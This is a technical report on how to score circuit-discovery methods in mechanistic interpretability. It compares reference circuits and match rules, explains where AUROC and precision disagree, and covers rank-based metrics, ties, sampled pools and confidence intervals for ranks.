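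The expanded circuit is the right one to run, but it is a poor reference for scoring edge overlap. A method that returned exactly the 30 listed edges would have 5% recall against the expanded circuit's 587, and one that returned all 587 would have 5% precision against the 30. Neither figure shows whether the method found the right connections, because InterpBench's training intervenes only on whole components and so doesn't establish which of a component's outgoing edges the network uses. InterpBench is suited to node matching, but exact edge matching is safer on a compiled network.

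### When overlap and faithfulness disagree

Seth and colleagues ran six methods on IOI in GPT-2 Small and measured both overlap and faithfulness, using 256 prompts for the search and 256 for the evaluation. Three of the methods have not yet appeared in this report. EAP-GP is a variant of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the network. IBCircuit trains a mask that keeps some components and suppresses others. CD-T splits each activation into a part relevant to the answer and a remainder, and follows both through the network.

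The table shows how many of the 15 reference heads were among each method's top 15 components. The Jaccard index of two sets is the number of components in both divided by the number in either. For example, EAP-GP's list and the reference share 10 of their 20 distinct components, so the index is 0.50.

| Method | Reference heads found | Jaccard index | Faithfulness, resampling | Faithfulness, zero ablation |
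|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 of 15 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| EAP | 9 of 15 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 of 15 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

CD-T found none of the reference heads but scored best under zero ablation, while EAP-GP found the most and scored second-worst. Seth and colleagues conclude that CD-T's selection is faithful but differs from the circuit in the literature, and that only a comparison with the known heads reveals the difference.

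The match rule explains part of the result. The reference contains only attention heads, but 12 of CD-T's 15 components are MLP layers (every one in the network), so its recall could not have exceeded 20%. CD-T's high ranking of MLP layers may still be correct, because Wang and colleagues found in early tests that GPT-2 Small cannot do the task without the MLP layers after the first. Comparing CD-T's top 15 heads with the reference would be a fairer test.

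The two kinds of score also apply to circuits of different sizes. Overlap uses the top 15 components, but the faithfulness tests keep 109 of all 156 components (about 70%). At least 97 of these must be heads, and 97 heads chosen at random would include about 10 of the 15 reference heads. CD-T's high faithfulness therefore doesn't show that the network can do the task without the canonical heads. ACDC's low scores are also hard to interpret, since Seth and colleagues attribute them to forcing its edges into a fixed number of nodes.

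### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can also differ because the search found different parts of the same mechanism. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. The input is five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model should continue with the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control condition. They used ACDC to extract three circuits per condition from each of five Pythia language models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

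The circuits varied a great deal even within a band. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average Jaccard index of 0.385 over their edges. Two circuits of equal size with that index share 56% of their edges, so using one as the reference would give the other a recall of only 56%, even though the same method found both on the same task in the same network. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less, with an average index of 0.366. Across the five models, the difference between these two averages was small but statistically clear, ranging from 0.013 to 0.032.

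Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges that differed between conditions did different things. They took the edges common to all five conditions and added edges found in only one. Specialised edges should have helped mainly on the band they came from, but the average gain on the other conditions was 81% to 97% as large, depending on the model. In the four larger models, edges shared by most conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate computations.

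The circuits weren't fully interchangeable, though. In the largest model, circuits extracted with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits extracted with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the circuits for common words. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six networks where direct ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different components, the tests found differences in both structure and function.

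These results depend on keeping only the edges that ACDC selected. A more permissive evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, the same expansion Geng and colleagues used. This raised the circuits' accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. For InterpBench, the expansion preserves what the node labels mean, but for ACDC, it credits the method with connections it had rejected.

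### Is there a single circuit to find?

A deeper objection to matching is that a network may have no unique circuit for a behaviour. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data and assumptions allow only one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They used networks small enough to check every candidate, including one that computes XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true) with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

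Many subnetworks computed XOR perfectly on their own, and for a given subnetwork, several assignments of logic gates to neurons fitted the activations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network did not give a single answer either. Both candidate algorithms passed every intervention test, each at several locations.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found something similar in GPT-2. They trained a mask to select a small set of edges that performs IOI with everything else set to zero, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and both produced the right name every time. They shared only 96 edges, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen and colleagues argue that benchmarks such as Tracr and InterpBench are built on the mistaken assumption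 that there is one correct circuit.

It is less clear that GPT-2 has two independent mechanisms for IOI. The second circuit works alone, but removing the first from the full network lowers accuracy to 46%, about the same as guessing between two names, even though 93% of the second circuit's edges remain. An optimiser searching tens of thousands of edges may be able to find many subsets that work in isolation, even if the intact network does not use each of them as a separate mechanism.

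*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that whether a circuit is identifiable also depends on which tests it has to pass. Suppose components A and B each compute the answer, and the network responds correctly if either one does. A and B are then both sufficient circuits of minimal size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them. But corrupting A alone doesn't break the behaviour, as it would if A were the whole mechanism. Corrupting A alone, B alone and then both together rules out each one-component explanation and leaves the one with two redundant components. More varied interventions can therefore settle some cases that faithfulness alone leaves open.

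Networks with planted circuits narrow the problem further, because their training enforces many of the assumptions that Chen and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks. Resampling components outside the circuit barely changes the outputs of InterpBench's networks, so a method that returns those components is wrong under that ablation, unless they are redundant in a way the benchmark's tests missed. The labels still don't specify which edges between the circuit's components matter. Success on these networks also doesn't show what a method would do in a network with several mechanisms, where it might return one of them, or a mixture, without warning.

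### Matching the rule to the claim

The best test of whether a method finds the right components is exact node membership on planted circuits, using the same ablation that defined the labels. The reference for testing whether it finds the right connections should be a compiled network, and the match should treat queries, keys and values separately if the method does.

Overlap with the IOI circuit supports only the claim that the method agrees with a human analysis. Researchers should publish the list of reference heads, report precision as well as recall, and leave MLP layers out of the ranking because the original study left them out. If the method picks a head that isn't on the list, it disagrees with the human analysis but isn't necessarily wrong.

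If the claim is only that a method returns a working circuit, researchers should run exactly the edges it returned on new prompts, rather than judge the edges by membership. This test can mislead too, since Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can be better for the circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour less well. To support a claim that two kinds of input use different mechanisms, researchers should show that the two circuits overlap clearly less than circuits from repeated searches on the same kind of input, and that each circuit does worse on the other kind of input than its size would explain.

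## Scoring recovery across the whole graph

After settling the reference circuit and the match rule, researchers still have to decide how large a circuit to take from the method. EAP gives every edge a score, and ACDC returns a different circuit for each value of its threshold τ, so the same method can do well at one setting and badly at another. The usual solution is to score the method across all settings and report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC avoids the need to pick a threshold, but it gives very little weight to the few top-ranked edges that a researcher would study.

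### From a threshold to a curve

At a given threshold, a returned edge is a true positive if it belongs to the reference circuit and a false positive if it does not. Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of the circuit's edges that are returned. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of edges in the graph that are outside the circuit. Precision is the share of returned edges that belong to the circuit, so it depends on both true and false positives.

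Suppose a method ranks ten edges, and the three true ones come first, third and seventh. Lowering the threshold adds one edge at a time:

| Edges returned | True | False | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 14% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 67% | 14% | 67% |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 100% | 57% | 43% |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 100% | 100% | 30% |

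The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It runs from the empty circuit, where both are 0%, to the full graph, where both are 100%. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen true edge scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. In the example, 16 of the 21 pairs of a true and a false edge are in the right order, so AUROC is 0.76. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and random rankings average 0.5. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

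Because ACDC returns separate circuits instead of a ranking, its curve has gaps. Suppose the only circuits available in the example are the ones with three and seven edges. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.83. Joining them pessimistically, so that recall stays flat until the next circuit's false positive rate and then jumps, gives 0.71. The full ranking's 0.76 lies between the two.

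Conmy and colleagues joined the points pessimistically and ignored any circuit that another setting beat on both recall and false positive rate. Under these rules, trying more thresholds can raise the area but never lower it. The chance level is also no longer 0.5. A single random circuit with half of all the edges has a recall and a false positive rate of about 50%, which gives a pessimistic area of about 0.25.

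### How ACDC was validated in 2023

Conmy and colleagues treated circuit discovery as a classification problem in which each edge is either in the reference circuit or not. They compared ACDC with two older methods that they adapted to the task. Subnetwork Probing (SP) trains a mask that chooses which components to keep, with a penalty for keeping many. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks components by a gradient estimate much like EAP's. Both methods select components rather than edges, so Conmy and colleagues counted each method as returning every edge between two components it selected.

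Two of the five reference circuits came from Tracr, and the other three were the hand-found circuits for IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than. In the Greater-Than task, GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The IOI and Greater-Than analyses described connections between groups of components, so Conmy and colleagues linked every member of one group to every member of the next. The Greater-Than analysis included all the early connections to the queries of certain heads, which would have made up more than half of the reference, so they kept only those from MLP layers.

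The table shows each method's AUROC over edges when it searched with corrupted activations. The methods minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full network's output for the three language-model circuits, and output error for the Tracr circuits.

| Reference circuit | True edges | ACDC | HISP | SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.805 | 0.937 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.693 | 0.806 |
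| IOI | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.823 |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | 10 | 0.679 | 0.679 | 0.525 |
| Tracr, reverse a list | 15 | 0.200 | 0.577 | 0.193 |

ACDC scored highest on the three language-model circuits. It also scored highest on them when Conmy and colleagues scored components instead of edges, which is fairer to the other two methods. The paper's text says ACDC also scored highest on list reversal, but its table shows HISP well ahead. ACDC scored 1.000 on both Tracr circuits with zero ablation, which those reference circuits assume.

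Conmy and colleagues stressed that the results depended strongly on the corrupted prompts and the metric. For the Tracr networks, they had to randomise the position information in the corrupted inputs because ACDC would otherwise have missed every component that depends only on position. Changing the metric could reverse the ranking of the methods. When they replaced the divergence with each task's own measure of success, ACDC's AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.589 on IOI, while HISP's rose to 0.836. On Greater-Than, ACDC's fell from 0.853 to 0.461, well below SP's 0.812. They argued for the divergence partly on the grounds that it recovered these circuits better, so they used the same circuits to choose the metric and to score the methods.

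The result in the paper's abstract is also for Greater-Than. ACDC selected 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the reference circuit, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 26%. This is far better than chance, since a random set of 68 edges would contain fewer than one true edge on average. But the scoring was somewhat lenient, because it counted an edge between two connected groups as correct whether or not anyone had tested that edge.

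This run used the task's own metric, the same one used when ACDC scored an AUROC of 0.461. The two figures are compatible because the 68-edge circuit is at the far left of the ROC curve, where the false positive rate is zero. AUROC averages recall over all false positive rates from 0% to 100%, and even a rate of 1% means more than 300 false edges. Most of the score therefore comes from circuits with too many false edges to be useful.

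The IOI results also show how much the recovered circuit can change along the curve. At τ = 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Conmy and colleagues had to lower τ to about 0.004 to recover the negative heads, which push against the correct name. The resulting circuit had 443 edges and included some heads that are not in the reference. With logit difference as the metric, ACDC did not find the negative heads at any threshold.

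### Few true edges among many false ones

AUROC can also make a method look much better than it is. Suppose a graph has 32,000 edges, of which 100 are true, and a method has 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. It returns 90 true edges and 319 of the 31,900 false ones. Its precision is 90 / 409, or 22%, so nearly four out of five edges it returns are false. Yet its ROC curve passes close to the ideal top left corner, and the area under it is at least 0.89 even with pessimistic joining.

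Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would mean cutting the false edges from 319 to 90. The false positive rate would fall from 1% to 0.28%, a difference barely visible on a plot from 0% to 100%.

Precision depends on how rare the true edges are, which the ROC curve does not show. If π is the share of edges that are true, then

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate)

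The table applies the same recall of 90% and false positive rate of 1% to graphs of different sizes. The last row uses a circuit from *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), in which Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues searched the language model CodeLlama-13B for the edges it uses to evaluate Boolean expressions. Their circuit gives an idea of the imbalance in a larger model, though it is not a ground truth. By coincidence, the circuit has as many edges as the IOI reference.

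| Circuit | True edges | All edges | True edges returned | False edges returned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1,041 | 32,923 | 937 | 319 | 75% |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 32,923 | 236 | 327 | 42% |
| Example above | 100 | 32,000 | 90 | 319 | 22% |
| Boolean expressions | 1,041 | 3,872,820 | 937 | 38,718 | 2% |

The problem also appears on planted circuits, where true edges are much less rare. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network on circuits with known edges to predict the edges of new ones. They tested this method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), on 16 held-out networks, most of them from InterpBench. True edges made up 5.7% of the median graph. GCL's median AUROC was 0.946, but when it was limited to the number of edges in the true circuit, its median precision was 0.534 and its median recall 0.462. Some of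 the edges counted as false may be real connections, since InterpBench's labels are reliable only for whole components. However, ACDC was scored against the same labels and had a precision of 0.708 and a recall of 0.562, despite a slightly lower median AUROC than GCL.

AUROC also understated how much GCL depends on passing information between connected edges. When Tan and colleagues removed this step, AUROC fell only from 0.946 to 0.926, while precision fell from 0.534 to 0.381 and recall from 0.462 to 0.300.

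These AUROC values come from circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, with straight lines between the points. Most of the graphs are so small that the lowest sizes allow at most an edge or two. When Tan and colleagues used every available threshold instead, ACDC rose from below GCL to first place, with a median of 0.979. PGExplainer, a method they adapted from work on explaining graph neural networks, fell from 0.950 to 0.887. Neither comparison treats the methods quite equally. In the second, ACDC has at most 16 points from its sweep, while methods that score edges have one for every distinct score.

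### AUROC is an average rank

Writing AUROC in terms of ranks makes these results easier to understand. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove that AUROC is 1 minus the average false positive rate at the scores of the true items. The false positive rate at a true edge's score is the share of false edges that rank above it, so AUROC is 1 minus the average of these shares over all true edges.

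If only one component is true and it has rank r among N candidates, then r − 1 of the N − 1 false ones rank above it:

AUROC = 1 − (r − 1)/(N − 1)

A head ranked 27th of 144 therefore has an AUROC of 1 − 26/143, or 0.82. An edge ranked 500th of 32,000 has an AUROC of 0.98, although a researcher working down the list would examine 499 wrong edges before reaching it. The same rank gives a higher AUROC when there are more candidates, so splitting each head into query, key and value inputs can raise AUROC if most of the new edges are easy to rule out.

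With K true edges, the formula becomes

AUROC = 1 − (r̄ − (K + 1)/2)/(N − K)

where r̄ is the average rank of the true edges. In the ten-edge example, the ranks 1, 3 and 7 average 3.67, which gives 1 − (3.67 − 2)/7, or 0.76 as before. For a given graph and circuit, AUROC depends on nothing except this average.

Two very different rankings can therefore have the same AUROC. Suppose that, in the earlier graph with 100 true edges among 32,000, method A ranks 319 false edges first and then all 100 true ones. Method B ranks 90 true edges first, then 3,190 false ones, then the last 10 true ones. True edges have an average of 319 false edges above them in both rankings, so both methods have an AUROC of 0.99. But in the top 100 edges, A has a precision of 0% and B has a precision of 90%.

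Average precision, a common summary of the precision-recall curve, is the mean of the precision values at the ranks of the true edges. It separates the two methods, with A scoring 0.13 and B scoring 0.90. Average precision and AUROC differ here because they weight mistakes differently. McDermott and colleagues show that swapping a true edge with the false edge directly above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises average precision more near the top.

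### When AUROC is useful, and what to report with it

Many researchers conclude that precision-recall curves are better than ROC curves when true items are rare. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves*, describe them as more informative for highly skewed data. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating image analysis, warns that AUROC neglects precision when classes are imbalanced. McDermott and colleagues disagree with the general rule and argue that the choice should depend on which mistakes matter for the intended use, not on imbalance alone.

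Precision often matters more for circuits. A researcher who plans to interpret 100 edges by hand needs most of them to be right, and would much prefer method B. Method A can be preferable if the method is only a first filter. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest running a fast method such as EAP before their slower one. If the filter passes on the top 3,200 edges, method A keeps all 100 true edges, while B loses 10 that the slower method cannot recover. AUROC does not distinguish A from B here either, so the figure to report for a filter is recall at the number of edges it passes on.

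AUROC is most useful as a general check of whether a method orders edges sensibly, before anyone has decided how to use the method. It is also easier to compare across graphs than average precision. When every edge is ranked, the chance level of AUROC is 0.5 however rare the true edges are, whereas the average precision of a random ranking is roughly the share of edges that are true. That share is about 0.3% in the graph with 100 true edges and 5.7% in Tan and colleagues' median graph, so an average precision of 0.3 would be a much stronger result in the graph with 100 true edges.

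The most useful figure to report beside AUROC is precision at the true size, where the method returns exactly as many edges as the reference contains. Precision and recall are then equal, so one number covers both. But a researcher studying a new behaviour won't know the true size, so an evaluation should also give precision and recall at the threshold the method would use in practice.

The full precision-recall curve shows precision and recall at other circuit sizes, as long as it includes the chance level and doesn't join distant points with straight lines, which Davis and Goadrich point out is incorrect. Suppose ACDC returns 50 of the 100 true edges with no false ones at one threshold, and the only other point is the full graph. A straight line between the two points gives a precision of about 50% at 75% recall. But if the remaining true edges are spread evenly among the false ones, finding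 25 more of them also brings in half the false edges, 15,950 in total, and precision falls below 0.5%.

Papers should also publish the score for each circuit, because an average can hide large differences. In the 2023 test, ACDC and HISP had nearly equal average AUROCs over the five circuits, 0.717 and 0.709. ACDC was clearly ahead on three circuits, tied on one and far behind on list reversal, where the ablation did not suit the reference. Gupta and colleagues plotted the AUROC for each of their 16 planted circuits, which revealed one network where every method except EAP beat ACDC, even though ACDC was among the best methods overall.

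Pooling the edges of several circuits into one precision-recall curve is even riskier. McDermott and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the area under this curve favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. A pooled score could therefore favour methods that do well on circuits with a large share of true edges.

AUROC values from different papers are rarely comparable, so a paper has to report how it matched edges and traced the curve. Bhaskar and colleagues scored ACDC on the components of two circuits and got 0.811 for IOI and 0.960 for Greater-Than. Conmy and colleagues had originally reported 0.880 and 0.890. Only Bhaskar and colleagues' scores show ACDC doing much better on Greater-Than than on IOI. They used different prompts, counted a component as found if any returned edge touched it, and left MLP layers out of the IOI comparison.

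## Reading the rank of a true component among many candidates

AUROC averages over all true components, but papers often highlight a single rank, such as "the method ranked a true head 5th of 144". The strength of such a result depends on how many true heads could have taken 5th place, what the other candidates were, and how close their scores were.

### What chance alone would produce

If only one of the 144 heads is true and a method ranks them at random, the true head is equally likely to have any rank. The probability that it ranks in the top 5 is 5/144, or about 3.5%.

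Most circuits contain several heads, which makes a high rank for one of them much less surprising. If K of N candidates are true, the probability that at least one of them lands in the top r is

1 − C(N − K, r) / C(N, r)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n. The fraction is the probability that false candidates fill all r top places. For 15 true heads among 144 and r = 5, it is (129 × 128 × 127 × 126 × 125) / (144 × 143 × 142 × 141 × 140), or 0.57. A random ordering therefore puts a true head in the top 5 with probability 43%.

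The table gives the chance levels for a single head and for the three versions of the IOI circuit described earlier, which have 4, 15 and 26 heads. The last column is the average rank of the best-ranked true head, (N + 1)/(K + 1).

| True heads among 144 | At least one in top 5 | At least one in top 10 | Average best rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 7% | 72.5 |
| 4 | 13% | 25% | 29 |
| 15 | 43% | 68% | 9.1 |
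| 26 | 64% | 87% | 5.4 |

The 3.5% figure applies only if the researcher named the head before seeing the ranking. A researcher who looks at the ranking first and then reports a true head is reporting the best of 26 if the full circuit counts, and a random ordering would place that head about 5th on average.

Counting the reference heads near the top is more informative. Seth and colleagues compared six methods, each of which had a top 15 drawn from 156 components. Fifteen of the 156 were reference heads, so a random top 15 would contain 1.4 of them on average. The chance that it would contain ten or more, as EAP-GP's did, is less than one in a hundred million. The chance that it would contain two or more is 44%, so the two that ACDC found are no evidence that its ranking was better than random.

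### Why a random ordering is too easy to beat

These calculations treat every candidate as equally plausible, but usually most are implausible. Suppose 100 of the 144 heads have almost no effect on the task, and any sensible method ranks them at the bottom. A method that only separates out these heads, and orders the other 44 at random, puts a single true head in the top 5 with probability 11%, compared with 3.5% when all 144 are ordered at random. With 15 true heads, the probability of at least one in the top 5 rises from 43% to 89%.

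A larger pool makes this worse if the extra candidates are easy to rule out. For example, patching each head separately at each position in a pair of 15-token prompts gives 2,160 head-position pairs. Suppose the prompts first differ at the 11th token, roughly where the second name comes in an IOI sentence. In GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so everything before the 11th token is identical in the two runs. Patching there has no effect, and 1,440 of the pairs score exactly zero. A pair ranked 20th is in the top 0.9% of the full pool but only the top 2.8% of the 720 pairs that could have an effect.

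Mixing different kinds of component can have an even larger effect. Zheng and colleagues treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a node, and their chance baseline picks k nodes at random. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons and 144 heads, so 50 random nodes would include 0.04 of the 26 IOI heads on average, while 50 random heads would include 9. A method could therefore beat the baseline by a factor of more than 200 just by selecting only heads.

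A fairer baseline has the same easy advantages as the method but uses no information about the task's mechanism. One option is to compare the true head only with the other heads in its layer. Depth alone is a strong clue for IOI, because six of the 12 heads in GPT-2 Small's second-to-last layer belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. A method that ranked that layer's heads first, in random order, would put a true head at the top half the time.

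A second baseline ranks heads only by how much their output changes between the two prompts. EAP multiplies this change by a gradient, so a head with a large change can score highly even if the gradient is uninformative. Comparing the two rankings shows how much the gradient contributes. If the baseline ranks the true head 6th and EAP ranks it 5th, EAP is only a small improvement.

The third option is to run the same method on an untrained network with the same architecture and prompts. This network has learned nothing, so any success must come from the architecture, the prompts or the scoring rule. Repeating this with many random initialisations gives a realistic chance level. If the true head reaches the top 5 in 30 of 100 untrained networks, the chance level is about 30%, not 3.5%.

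This baseline has also been useful in another field. In *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction*, Berrendorf, Faerman and colleagues (2020) studied methods that match entries for the same thing in two databases, and found that their model ranked the right matches better than chance before any training. They suspected that the architecture, which combines information from linked entries, gave entries with many links similar representations. This would help because matching entries tend to have similar numbers of links. When they removed the step that combines this information, the untrained model did no better than chance.

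### Summarising several ranks

An evaluation on several known circuits produces several ranks. Suppose three networks each have one true component, and a method ranks these components 1st, 2nd and 40th. There are four common summaries:

- The mean rank is (1 + 2 + 40)/3, or 14.3.
- The median rank is 2.
- The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by each rank: (1 + 0.5 + 0.025)/3, or 0.51.
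- Hits at k is the share of ranks that are k or better. At k = 5 it is 2/3.

The mean rank depends mostly on the one failure, while the median does not depend on how bad that failure was. If the third rank improved from 40 to 10, the mean would fall to 4.3 and MRR would rise slightly to 0.53, but the median and hits at 5 would stay the same. Hits at k suits a researcher who can examine only k candidates, since a true component ranked k + 1 counts the same as one ranked last.

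MRR gives heavy weight to first place. Dropping from 1st to 2nd lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, as much as dropping from 2nd to the end of an infinitely long list. This is a drawback when several heads have similar effects and small changes in the prompts can swap their places. Berrendorf and colleagues advise against relying on MRR, though *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues, 2022) notes that the theoretical arguments against it are disputed.

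Several true heads in the same network also lower each other's ranks. A perfect method would rank three true heads 1, 2 and 3, which gives an MRR of only 0.61. Work on databases of facts usually corrects for this by filtering the list, which means removing the other true items before ranking each one. If the ranks 1, 2 and 40 came from one network, the filtered ranks would be 1, 1 and 38, and MRR would rise from 0.51 to 0.68. Reports of MRR therefore need to include whether the list was filtered.

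### Adjusting for the size of the pool

How good a rank is depends on the number of candidates. Berrendorf and colleagues point out that a mean rank of 10 may be strong among a million candidates, but random scoring would achieve it among 20. They also tested the same trained model on test sets of different sizes, where a smaller test set meant fewer candidates. The model's mean rank and hits at 1 improved as the test set shrank.

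They corrected for this with the adjusted mean rank index, which Hoyt and colleagues extended to MRR and hits at k. All three adjusted scores have the form

adjusted score = (score − chance) / (best − chance)

where "chance" is the average score of a random ordering and "best" is the perfect score. A result of 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. For N candidates, the chance level is (N + 1)/2 for the mean rank and k/N for hits at k. For MRR it is the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on up to 1/N. The table applies the adjustment to ranks 1, 2 and 40 in pools of two sizes.

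| Summary | Raw score | Adjusted, 144 candidates | Adjusted, 40 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 14.3 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| MRR | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Hits at 5 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The mean rank changes most, because a rank of 40 is last in the smaller pool but in the top third of the larger one. When each network has one true component and the pools are the same size, the adjusted mean rank equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

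The adjustment can reverse comparisons between datasets. Hoyt and colleagues tested four models that fill in missing facts, using datasets with between 14 and about 40,000 entries. One model had a higher raw MRR on the smallest dataset than on the largest, but its adjusted MRR was higher on the largest.

Hoyt and colleagues also propose a z-score, which divides the difference from chance by the standard deviation under random ordering. The z-score relies on a normal approximation that can fail badly with few circuits. In the example with 144 candidates, two hits out of three give a z-score of 6.0, which under a normal distribution has a probability of about one in a billion. The exact probability of at least two hits in three is 0.35%, or about one in 280. Researchers should use the exact calculation when they have so few circuits.

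None of these adjustments solves the problem of irrelevant candidates, because they all compare the method with a random ordering. A head ranked 27th among 144 candidates has an adjusted mean rank of 0.64. Adding 2,016 candidates with no effect, all ranked below it, would raise the score to 0.98. Replacing the chance term with the score of one of the stronger baselines avoids this.

### Ties

A rank is ambiguous when several candidates have the same score. This is common in circuit discovery, since some methods return a set without ordering it and patching gives many components a score of exactly zero. Berrendorf and colleagues looked through published code and found four different rules:

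- The optimistic rank places the true item first among those with the same score.
- The pessimistic rank places it last.
- The realistic rank is the average of the optimistic and pessimistic ranks.
- The non-deterministic rank is wherever the sorting algorithm happens to put it.

Suppose a method selects 20 of the 144 heads without ordering them, and the true head is one of the 20. The true head's optimistic rank is 1, its pessimistic rank is 20 and its realistic rank is 10.5. A method that gave all 144 heads the same score would give every true head a perfect optimistic rank, but a realistic rank of 72.5, which is the chance level. This is why Berrendorf and colleagues recommend the realistic rank.

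The non-deterministic rank is the hardest to detect because it looks like an ordinary rank. If the code lists heads from the first layer to the last and the sorting algorithm keeps tied heads in their original order, heads in earlier layers will rank above later ones with the same score. The rank then depends partly on the order of the list.

Using the realistic rank to compute MRR can understate the score when candidates tie. If the true head ties with 19 others for first place, its realistic rank is 10.5, which gives a reciprocal rank of 0.10. Averaging the reciprocals of all 20 possible ranks gives 0.18. This second figure is better to use because it matches the average result of breaking the tie at random many times.

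### Ranks in a sampled pool

Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 Small exactly takes one run of the network per edge. One could save runs by patching only the true edge and a random sample of others, then reporting the true edge's rank among them. Researchers have often evaluated recommender systems with large catalogues in an equivalent way. Krichene and Rendle (2021), in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*, show that this can reverse the order of the systems being compared.

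In one example, three recommenders each rank one relevant item among 10,000 in five test cases. Each recommender is scored by hits at 10, first on the full catalogue and then on the relevant item plus 99 randomly sampled others.

| Recommender | Ranks in the full catalogue | Hits at 10, full | Hits at 10, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 |
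| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 |

Recommender A never puts the relevant item in its top 10 but has a perfect sampled score. An item ranked 100th of 10,000 has 99 items above it, about 1% of the catalogue, so a sample of 99 contains one of them on average, and the item's sampled rank is around 2. In general, if r is the relevant item's rank among all n items and m is the number sampled, each sampled item ranks above the relevant item with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1). The number of sampled items above it follows a binomial distribution with m draws.

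The same would happen with edges. An edge ranked 300th of 32,491 would come first among 99 sampled edges 40% of the time and reach the top 5 more than 99% of the time. Although 299 edges rank above it, a reader might conclude the method nearly pinpoints it.

Repeating the sampling does not help, because the error is a bias rather than noise. Of the measures that Krichene and Rendle tested, only AUROC kept the same expected value under sampling. They offer a simple correction that scales the sampled rank r̃ back up before computing the metric:

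estimated rank = 1 + (n − 1)(r̃ − 1)/m

In Krichene and Rendle's example, the correction turns a sampled rank of 2 into 102, close to the true rank of 100. But a sampled rank of 1 stays at 1, and no estimate can fall between 1 and 102. *Towards Reliable Item Sampling*, a 2022 paper on recommendation evaluation, describes the same limit and puts the resolution at about 1% of the pool when 100 items are sampled from 10,000. Corrected scores also vary more from sample to sample than uncorrected ones, and Krichene and Rendle recommend avoiding sampling where possible.

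For circuits, a researcher can avoid this problem by scoring every edge with a fast method such as edge attribution patching (EAP) and reporting ranks in the full pool. If the researcher uses the fast method only to choose which edges to patch, any true edge it discards has to count as a miss. Otherwise the reported ranks cover only the true edges that were easy to find.

### Confidence intervals for ranks

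Even in the full pool, a rank is only an estimate. A head's score is usually an average over prompts, and different prompts would give a slightly different average. If many heads have similar scores, a small change in one head's score can move it many places in the ranking.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, show how to calculate this uncertainty. They illustrate the method with five areas of the United States, ranked by how well children do compared with their parents:

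| Area | Estimated mobility | Standard error | Estimated rank | 95% set for the rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linton | 0.608 | 0.014 | 1 | 1 |
| Gordon | 0.443 | 0.010 | 2 | 2 to 4 |
| Trenton | 0.433 | 0.010 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| Jordan | 0.413 | 0.050 | 4 | 2 to 5 |
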